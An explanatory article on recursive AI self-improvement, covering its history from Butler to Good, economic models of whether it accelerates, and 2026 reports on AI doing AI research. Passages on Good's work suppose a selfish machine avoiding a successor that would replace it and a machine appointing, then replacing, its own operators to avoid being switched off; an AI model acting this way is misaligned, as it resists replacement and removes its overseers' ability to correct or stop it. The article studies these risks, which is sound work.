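# Machines that design and repair machines: the arguments for economic abundance and for human extinction

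## What does it mean for machines to design, test and repair machines?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help to make still better ones. An AI system's successor is the next system it helps to design, train or build. Machines have made parts for other machines since the Industrial Revolution, but people designed, tested and repaired the new machines. Recursive self-improvement begins when machines take over some of that work.

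Some writers expect the process to end scarcity, since machines would eventually produce whatever people need with hardly any human work. Others expect people to lose control of it and perhaps die out. A third group, many of them economists, expect it to run into limits and produce ordinary economic growth.

### Three loops

The improvement from one generation to the next may be in AI software, the chips that run it, or the factories and robots that make physical goods.

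The software loop can run fastest. An AI model is a large file of numbers and the code that runs it, so a better training method can yield a more capable model on the same chips, and engineers can copy the result to many machines at little cost. In the chip loop, an AI system helps to design a processor, a factory makes it, and the faster processor trains and runs the next AI system. Each cycle has to wait months for fabrication, in plants that take years to build. The physical loop includes robots that assemble robots, the mines and power stations that supply them, and the repair crews, eventually made up of machines, that keep all of it running.

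The loops reinforce one another, but they can progress at different speeds. Software could improve quickly inside data centres while the supply of houses and food barely changed. Abundance in the everyday sense requires the physical loop. Machines would also need that loop to operate without people, because a data centre that depends on human technicians to replace failed parts would not run for long without them.

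Adding hardware does not by itself create a loop of self-improvement. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) gives the example of a system that buys more memory of the kind it already has, which makes it faster but no better at improving itself. A system that engineered a faster kind of memory would qualify.

### One turn of the software loop

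Suppose an AI system is working on its successor. It reviews the results of earlier training runs, proposes a change, such as a filter that discards garbled text from the training data, and writes the code. A full-scale training run is far too expensive to repeat for every such idea, so the system trains two small models that differ only in whether the filter is on, and compares them.

The comparison is difficult. Two runs can differ by luck, so the system has to repeat them from different random starting points. A gain in small models may disappear in large ones. A general-purpose system also has no single score. Yampolskiy notes that progress in one area can come with losses in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is better at all. For example, a filter that removes garbled text from the training data might also remove computer code, so the new model would do better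 on history questions but program worse.

Both the experiments and the finished model need repair. Experiments fail for ordinary reasons, such as a crash, a bug in the filter, or test questions that leaked into the training data, and a person or machine has to find the fault and run the experiment again. The finished model will also have faults, such as inventing citations or ignoring half of an instruction, and further training has to correct them without making the model worse in other ways.

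The changes that pass testing go into one large training run, and if the resulting model passes its own tests, it becomes the successor. The cycle is complete only when the successor takes over the work of proposing and testing changes. If it is better at conversation but no better at AI research, the next cycle will go no faster than the last.

In principle, a machine could look for proofs instead of running experiments. Yampolskiy describes a family of designs, including the "Gödel machines" of Schmidhuber and his co-authors, that consider every possible string of source code up to some length and adopt one they can prove is an improvement. Such a search would find a better program if one existed, but no computer could finish it in practice. Machines must therefore rely on trial and error, and tests can miss faults that a proof would have ruled out.

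Yampolskiy reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that gets better at getting better, without diminishing returns. One of his counterexamples is an optimiser, a program that makes other programs faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20 per cent and the second by 3 per cent (the figures are illustrative), and after a few more passes it would stop improving. The broader usage also covers processes whose gains shrink in this way, so whether AI research resembles the optimiser remains an empirical question.

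He also distinguishes direct improvement, in which the system makes every change itself, from indirect improvement, in which human researchers and AI tools work together. In 2015, before language models could write and run experiments, he knew of no working software that met his strict definition. He did see a limited version of indirect improvement, in which the tools kept improving while the researchers stayed the same.

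### From Butler to Turing

The idea is much older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. He applied evolution to machinery and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

Butler expected the new masters to be kind because they needed people to fuel, repair and build them, and so depended on people as people depend on livestock. He recognized that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without human help, and that people had every incentive to give them that ability. His letter ends with a call to destroy every machine.

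Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* traces how his argument had changed. He compared a complicated machine to a city and argued that machines already reproduce collectively, since other machines produce nearly all of them. He no longer looked for a single machine that could reproduce itself. He had also grown gloomier, and now described machines as parasites on people's preference for material gain, with the market paying people to make them breed "better and better".

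Butler left open how a machine could build anything as complicated as itself. The mathematician John von Neumann took up that problem in the 1940s. Living things do not become simpler with each generation, but *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1948) presents a natural reason to think machines would, and then answers it. A machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it, plus the equipment to read the description and carry it out. The parent should therefore be more complicated than the offspring, and each generation simpler than the last.

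His answer starts from a container in which elementary parts float in large numbers. About a dozen kinds of part are enough. Out of them he assembled, on paper, a machine with these components:

- a constructor, A, which builds whatever an instruction describes;
- a copier, B, which duplicates any instruction;
- a controller, C, which has A build the machine described, has B copy the instruction, inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

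The combination is D = A + B + C. Inserting an instruction that describes D, called I<sub>D</sub>, into D gives E = D + I<sub>D</sub>, which builds another E. This involves no infinite regress because the instruction does not have to describe itself. The constructor uses it as a plan, and the copier duplicates it without reading it. Von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene.

The construction removes a logical objection and does little more. It assumes a plentiful supply of finished parts, which real factories have to work to obtain, and E only makes copies, whereas recursive self-improvement needs a better design. Von Neumann did think that machines above a critical size could build others more complex than themselves, in a process that could become "explosive", while machines below that size could build only simpler ones. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early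 writing on the dangers of AI, quotes his 1949 lectures on this. More than sixty years later, Yampolskiy still called it the field's fundamental open problem whether any system can deliberately invent one more capable than itself.

The same lectures, printed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, also deal with repair. Von Neumann considered a computer with 5,000 vacuum tubes, each switching 100,000 times a second. If any single failure is fatal, the machine can run for about seven hours between failures only if tubes fail no more than about once in 10<sup>13</sup> switchings. By the same reasoning, a brain of 10<sup>10</sup> neurons, each active ten times a second for sixty years, would need an error rate of one in 2 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Tubes are far less reliable than this, and neurons probably are too.

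Engineers built computers that stopped at the first error so that a person could find it. An organism, by contrast, keeps working despite errors. It ignores the harmless ones, works around the others and repairs what it can later. Von Neumann thought that a machine could do this only if its parts had considerable autonomy, and he added that autonomous parts can work against each other. So the autonomy that would let machines work without human repairers may also make them harder to control.

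Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, approached the question of control by considering how a machine might learn. In his BBC radio talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he imagined a machine that a schoolmaster teaches with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. A mechanic maintains it, and if he suspects a fault he may return it to an earlier state and have the lessons repeated. Engineers now do much the same with saved copies of a model in training. Turing thought that late in its education the machine would probably investigate its own rules for making choices.

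Turing thought such machines would soon outstrip people, since they would not die and could sharpen one another's wits. At some stage, he thought, people should expect them "to take control", as in *Erewhon*. He discussed this in part of one closing paragraph and did not say how the machines would take control.

### Good's inference and its condition

The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, joined these ideas into one argument. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that many writers date to 1965, reasoned as follows:

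1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, a very rapid rise in machine capability that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

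A machine that could out-design every human engineer might still not set off the explosion that Good thought was beyond question. The next improvement on itself could be too hard for it, or each improvement could help less than the one before. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose version of the argument Yampolskiy summarises, states the missing premise that an increase in intelligence must bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends largely on whether that premise holds.

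The condition in the last step concerns the machine's conduct, not its intelligence. A writer at Gizmodo remarked that people who quote the passage almost always leave the condition out, and Yampolskiy's quotation stops just before it. People who quote the passage also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good declared that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good's condition is also awkward because people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. They would need to trust its answer before they were able to control it.

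Good had described both outcomes earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that the explosion would leave all the problems of science and technology to machines and make human work unnecessary. Whether this led to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and he wrote that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

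A machine's aims could affect the intelligence explosion itself. Good (1962) noted that a selfish machine might not design a much better one, since the better one would replace it. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. In a 1970 passage that lukeprog quotes, Good doubted that people could rely on cutting the power, because the machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators and later replace them with robots.

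Later writers have names for the failures that Good's condition is meant to exclude. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what the people responsible for it intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape their future. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

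Radical abundance and extinction at the hands of machines both require very capable machines, so in Good's version both depend on every step of the argument up to the intelligence explosion. The outcome then depends on whether people can still correct and direct the machines. If they can, the machines' output is available for human purposes. Losing control makes extinction possible, but it takes further argument to show that everyone would die. Even with control, abundance for everyone is not guaranteed, because the machines would obey particular people, who may not share the output.

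### The fork on a chart

In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (2025), Wynne and Derr chart GDP per capita in the United States (the value of a year's output divided by the population) from 1870 to 2024, with several possible continuations to 2050. Both work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, but they wrote in their own names and not for the bank.

One line continues the historical trend of about 1.9 per cent growth a year, a rate that has held through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity and computers. Compounded, that rate would leave Americans about 63 per cent richer in 2050 than in 2024. Another line adds 0.3 percentage points a year from AI for a decade, which lifts growth to a little over 2 per cent. That boost is the low end of a range from economists at Goldman Sachs, whose median estimate was 1.5 points. The 0.3-point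 boost would make GDP per capita in 2050 about 3 per cent higher than on trend, a difference that Wynne and Derr put at a few thousand dollars.

The remaining lines show what Wynne and Derr call the technological singularity, in which AI surpasses human intelligence and changes the economy rapidly and unpredictably. In the benign version, machines become able to produce everything and scarcity ends, while in the other, machines overtake people, turn malevolent and cause human extinction. Both lines are hypothetical and don't come from a model. Wynne and Derr give no equation or probability for either and saw little empirical evidence for putting much weight on them.

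Their extinction story also assumes malevolence, which the argument doesn't need. Good's condition can fail if a machine competently pursues something other than what people intended. GDP per capita is also a poor indicator of extinction, because if machines kept producing while the population shrank, output per person could rise until nobody was left.

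## When would self-improvement accelerate, and when would it fade?

Good's argument depends on each generation of machines improving on the last by enough to keep the process going. Economists calculate how much is enough with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. It describes how research adds to technology when the easiest ideas are found first. Recent writers have replaced the researchers in Jones's equation with AI systems.

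### An equation for research

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes Jones's equation as

dA/dt = δ L<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1−β</sup>

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises.
- L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is.
- λ (at most 1) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because they repeat one another's work and have to coordinate.
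- β (above 0) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as A rises. Jones explained steady growth by arguing that better technology had supported a growing population, and with it more researchers.

Now suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people can. Let A stand for their efficiency, meaning the amount of research work they deliver per unit of computing, and let C be the computing available to run them. The research workforce is then L = CA, and the equation becomes

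dA/dt = δ C<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

A gain in efficiency now uses up an idea, which makes the next one harder to find, but it also enlarges the workforce that looks for the next one. If C stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>, so it rises over time if λ is greater than β, stays level if they are equal and falls if λ is smaller. λ > β is therefore the model's condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up while human labour, hardware and other outside inputs stay fixed.

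The model multiplies researchers without making any of them cleverer. Ord says that it describes a "labour explosion", and he treats it as a lower bound, since the machines could also work on their own intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these two kinds of progress. In its model, research consists of many tasks that must all be done, some of which only people can do. Better technology raises the work that AI does per unit of computing (efficiency) and shrinks the share of tasks left to people (capability). In such a model, efficiency alone cannot speed research up for ever, because the tasks left to people eventually limit the pace.

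### A worked example

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes one year and λ is 0.75. Each later doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before it. The table shows what happens if β is 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

| β | Exponent (1+λ−β) | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First 10 doublings | First 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.84 times as long | 2.5 months | 5.2 years | 6.1 years |
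| 0.75 | 1 | equally long | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.19 times as long | 4.8 years | 25 years | 164 years |

Ten doublings make the system about a thousand times as efficient, and twenty about a million times. The three cases would be hard to tell apart in the first year or two but very different later.

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 6.3 years. The curve becomes vertical at that point, which mathematicians call a singularity. In the bottom row, progress fades, which in this model means that each doubling takes longer than the last. Progress never stops, but efficiency grows roughly as the fourth power of time, which is slower than any exponential.

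Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in the vertical line. Researchers who use such models expect actual growth to depart from the curve before then, and claim only that the curve fits well for a while. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad describes a 1960 model by von Foerster and his co-authors in which world population reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

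### Why the length of each turn matters

Ord's main objection is that in the equation above, every small gain feeds back into research immediately. In practice, improvement comes in steps, because a better training method doesn't add to the research workforce until someone has trained a new system with it and put that system to work. The generation time is how long it takes to get from one working system to the next.

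Suppose that each turn takes a year and adds the square of the current level, so that a system at level 10 goes to 110, then to 12,210, then to about 149 million. If growth were continuous, this rule would produce a singularity, with the level becoming infinite at a finite date. With yearly steps, the level stays finite at every date, because only finitely many turns fit before it and each adds a finite amount. The same holds for any growth rule, however steep, as long as turns can't become shorter than some fixed minimum.

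Growth without limit in finite time therefore requires infinitely many turns in that time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on them take over the research that produces the doublings. After the first doubling the AI systems work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so the singularity arrives after four years.

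A singularity occurs only if the turns of the self-improvement loop shorten quickly enough. If they last 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, the total time is still infinite and no singularity occurs. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the lengths of the turns add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. A fixed gain at every turn meets the second condition, so a mathematical singularity of this kind depends almost entirely on how short the turns can become, rather than on how much each one achieves.

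Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can approach zero. Developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, and developing a better method for a model's main training run takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, in seconds, but the scaffold is a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would soon run out. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that large training runs can take three months or more, which is already longer than the tenth doubling in the top row of the table. Past that point, progress could follow the curve only if each new model more than doubled efficiency or the runs became shorter. Chan and colleagues mention two ways around the delay, improving one model through further training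 and making training itself more efficient, but say it is unclear how far either can go.

The first nuclear reactor shows how much a delay can matter. According to Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), each neutron in Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite led on average to 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, so the reaction doubled only every two minutes. With the same multiplication and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delay gave Fermi time to shut it down. Yudkowsky uses the reactor to introduce the idea of a threshold and says he is not arguing by analogy.

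Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into a threshold for AI research. He divides how much a gain in AI raises later research productivity by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next. In his simplest model, extra money and staff speed up progress without moving the ratio across the threshold, so fast progress alone doesn't show that the loop amplifies itself. They also can't make a gain grow by more than this ratio in each cycle. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, for example, a gain could grow at most 2.25-fold in a year.

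### Fast growth, then a ceiling

Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would pass through these phases:

1. Human researchers produce steady exponential growth, as now.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The growth rate itself rises, so progress is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
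4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Self-improvement may level off before it reaches the greatest intelligence that physics allows. Silicon chips may be far worse than the best possible hardware, and neural networks may be far worse than the best possible algorithms. The data a system can gather during the explosion may leave out whole areas of knowledge, especially things that people never write down. The process could also stall earlier because of a limitation in the AI that started it. In Burtsev's model, too, the ratio falls back below 1 as a line of research runs out, and a new approach could raise it again.

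Under this account, an explosion would be hard to recognise while it was happening. Ord describes an AI measure that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. An economist using the power-law equation would infer a singularity, but if the pattern continued, the measure would stay finite at every date. He concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves at levels it has not yet reached. He suggests that AI companies might have to report their generation times.

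He thinks AI could be dangerous even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress and many of the same dangers.

### Estimates of λ and β

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. When technology grows at a steady rate, it doubles λ/β times for each doubling of the research workforce. If the workforce consists of AI, and AI efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of the workforce, then each doubling produces more than enough progress to double the workforce again.

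Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho tested this condition in 2024. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that the three found the ratio could exceed 1, though their evidence was imperfect and varied by context. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) went further, arguing that AI able to automate AI research could set off a runaway loop without more chips, because past returns to research on algorithms suggest that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden then developed a more detailed model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They acknowledge that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both rely heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and co-authors published in 2024, so the two are not independent confirmation.

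Chan and colleagues rely on a later analysis by Ho and Whitfill (2025), which found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for the "returns to research effort" in three subfields of AI research. On this measure, 1 is again the dividing line between acceleration and fading. If AI did all of the research, the returns stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

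Each of those conditions is doubtful, and Chan and colleagues describe the data as limited and the uncertainty as substantial. Eth and Davidson are among their co-authors, so some of the same people are interpreting the new data. AI companies also added researchers and computing power over the same years, so it is hard to tell what a larger workforce would have achieved with the same computing power. The prediction depends on that answer, because in a software-only explosion the workforce grows and computing power does not. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill call for experimental evidence.

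### Do experiments need ever more computing?

Each test of a new idea takes computing power. If a million AI researchers share the computers that a thousand people used to share, most of the researchers may spend their time waiting to run tests.

Whitfill, an economist at MIT, and Wu, at Yale, studied this with a version of Jones's equation in which progress depends on both thinking and computing power for research. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, so researchers with few computers can compensate by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra thinking helps little without extra experiments.

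With computing fixed, σ changes the condition for an explosion:

- If σ is above 1, explosive growth requires λ > β, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, it requires (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of computing in research.
- If σ is below 1, it requires β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as technology advances.

The top row of the table, with λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, meets the first condition. It fails the second if computing has a weight of one half, because half of 0.75 is less than 0.5. Whitfill and Wu consider the third condition fairly implausible. If it held, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

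They then estimated σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If firms raised computing per employee more than in proportion to that fall in relative price, σ is above 1. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that computing and thinking are strong substitutes and leaves an explosion possible.

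The second version counts experiments instead of raw computing. Leading models grew so much over the decade that an experiment at close to full scale became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. With this measure, σ came out at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

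Both estimates are weak evidence. They rest on 27 observations, one per firm and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to all four firms in every year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. They describe their results as similar in every check they ran, but in one check of the first version, which calculates the price of computing differently, the estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89. That is slightly below the threshold of 1 for an explosion, though the difference is within the margin of error.

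The two versions differ on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that small tests may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but that researchers already extrapolate from very small models with some success, and more research could improve the extrapolations. Whitfill and Wu add that a fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't change the condition for an explosion. If experiments a thousandth of full size are good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many, but that number still doesn't grow over time. To escape the limit, AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

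The summary that accompanied *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* suggests another way around limited compute. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, and could continue to do so. But in Whitfill and Wu's second model, a more efficient algorithm reduces the compute an experiment needs and makes the leading model more powerful in the same proportion, so the laboratory can run no more full-scale experiments than before. Better algorithms would help only if researchers can keep testing at a given level of capability while the leading models advance.

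AI research also needs computing for more than experiments. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues list separate shortages that could weaken the loop: people for the parts of research that AI can't do, and computing for experiments, for running the AI researchers, and for training the successor (for which they cite Gundlach and colleagues, 2025). A laboratory could discover a better way to train a model and still lack the chips for a training run large enough to benefit from it. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, since outsiders need those figures to estimate the returns.

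### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the same loop in 2008, before there were data to fit. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to improve one another, keep the results to itself and become able to dominate most industries. He observed that tools have always helped to make other tools, but that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and no more than three in human history had much changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

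Hanson's test case was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had the right idea years before almost anyone else and a skilled team to carry it out, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools take thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and that a small group of AI systems would face the same problem.

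Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He proposed a factor he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for producing more. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AI systems should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

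Engelbart's tools made his engineers somewhat more productive, but they did not produce more engineers. An AI system that does the research itself adds to L, the research labor in Jones's equation, with every gain in efficiency, so the feedback is much stronger. Hanson's example is therefore evidence against accelerating self-improvement through tools that assist people, but weaker evidence against it through machines that replace them. The example still applies to machines that can do most of the work but not all of it, because the remaining people would slow the feedback.

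Yudkowsky later sorted the possible outcomes by how much further improvement each improvement produces. In a "fizzle", exponentially more effort produces only steady gains, and a million copies of a genius achieve little more than one. In a "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and no single system contributes more than a small fraction of the total. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. Hanson had predicted rapid change, in which the world economy would come to double every month to every year.

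Yudkowsky's third outcome is the explosion. He argued that successive gains in the intelligence of human ancestors had not taken evolution longer and longer to produce, and that people had achieved agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could reinvest its gains in the size and speed of its own mind. This evidence is indirect. Evolution doesn't search for improvements the way a research laboratory does, and a species' past is weak evidence about the value of λ or β in machine learning.

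The two men also disagreed about whether the loop would close inside a single project or across the whole economy, but answering that question need not settle whether progress would accelerate. Burtsev shows that laboratories can be above the threshold together even if each is below it alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published results, shared software and departing staff. Neither would accelerate alone, but their combined ratio would be 1.1. Even if Hanson is right that progress comes from a large community, the community as a whole could still accelerate.

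### Thorstad's case for doubt

The philosopher Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then improve itself at an accelerating pace until it was as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He holds that this claim needs unusually strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

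Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014 the computer chip industry kept up Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, only by increasing its research effort eighteenfold. One argument is that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves rather than from whoever works on them, so AI researchers would run into it too.

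β measures diminishing returns of this sort, and growth in the model can accelerate despite them. Chips doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, once every two years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the chips, a ratio well above 1. If progress required only research effort, adding this loss of productivity to Solomonoff's example would lengthen his four years only to about 4.7. But chips also need factories, which cost billions and take years to build. The time and capital required for each turn of the loop would slow it a great deal, far more than falling research productivity on this scale.

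Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes arbitrarily fast and the last tenth does not speed up, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. A single slow step, such as building a power station or waiting for an experiment, can hold everything else back. Chan and colleagues reply that bottlenecks need not prevent an explosion if automation spreads quickly enough. They cite Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), who study a setting in which machines take over both software and hardware research. They concede that nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

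Thorstad also argues that intelligence lags far behind computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Part of this gap depends on the choice of scale, as Ord's discussion of chess shows. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad can fairly respond that somebody has to say which scale matters for designing a better AI. Jones's model avoids the problem by measuring efficiency, so it cannot predict how intelligent the machines would become.

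Thorstad is most persuasive when he criticizes other philosophers' arguments. Chalmers supported his premise, that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, by comparing Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the field's earliest days, when easy discoveries were still available, and that it cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), assumed that computers had doubled in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort. On that assumption, improvement becomes easier as a system grows more intelligent, and its intelligence goes to infinity in 18 months. The eighteenfold rise in effort contradicts the assumption. But Bostrom's version corresponds to an exponent of 2 in the equation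 above, and acceleration needs only an exponent greater than 1, so self-improvement might still accelerate even though his assumption was wrong.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much growth would count as an intelligence explosion. Thorstad disputes that general intelligence would increase by several orders of magnitude, but he allows that diminishing returns may be no great obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Chan and colleagues call it an intelligence explosion if years of progress fit into months. Self-improvement that ran for two years and then reached a limit could meet their definition but not Thorstad's, and people would have had those two years to try to supervise it.

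## How much of AI research do machines do now?

Most of the models of accelerating self-improvement begin when AI can do research as well as people. AI companies have not reached that point, but by late 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at some of them and running many of their experiments. Outsiders know this mainly because the companies chose to publish it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases of information".

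### The share of the work

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, its AI model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase that May. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a coding agent (a program that writes, runs and corrects code by itself), the share was in the low single digits. The 80 per cent figure covers only lines that reach production, and company leaders put the share at 90 per cent or more including scripts and experimental code.

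The share of code that machines write does not measure how much of the research they do. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. People also had far more code to review, and review became a bottleneck. *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the essay a "bait and switch" because it showed faster coding under human direction rather than a system improving itself.

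In September Anthropic published an index that covers research as well as code. Its scale, from the research institute Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction, while at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

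IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the AL ratings, so Anthropic relied on its own AI to judge how much work that AI does. The 26 per cent figure also counts a task in full once it reaches AL4, so modest improvements in many tasks just below that cut-off could account for much of the jump since February.

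OpenAI claimed that month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including jobs that would take an experienced researcher a few days. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

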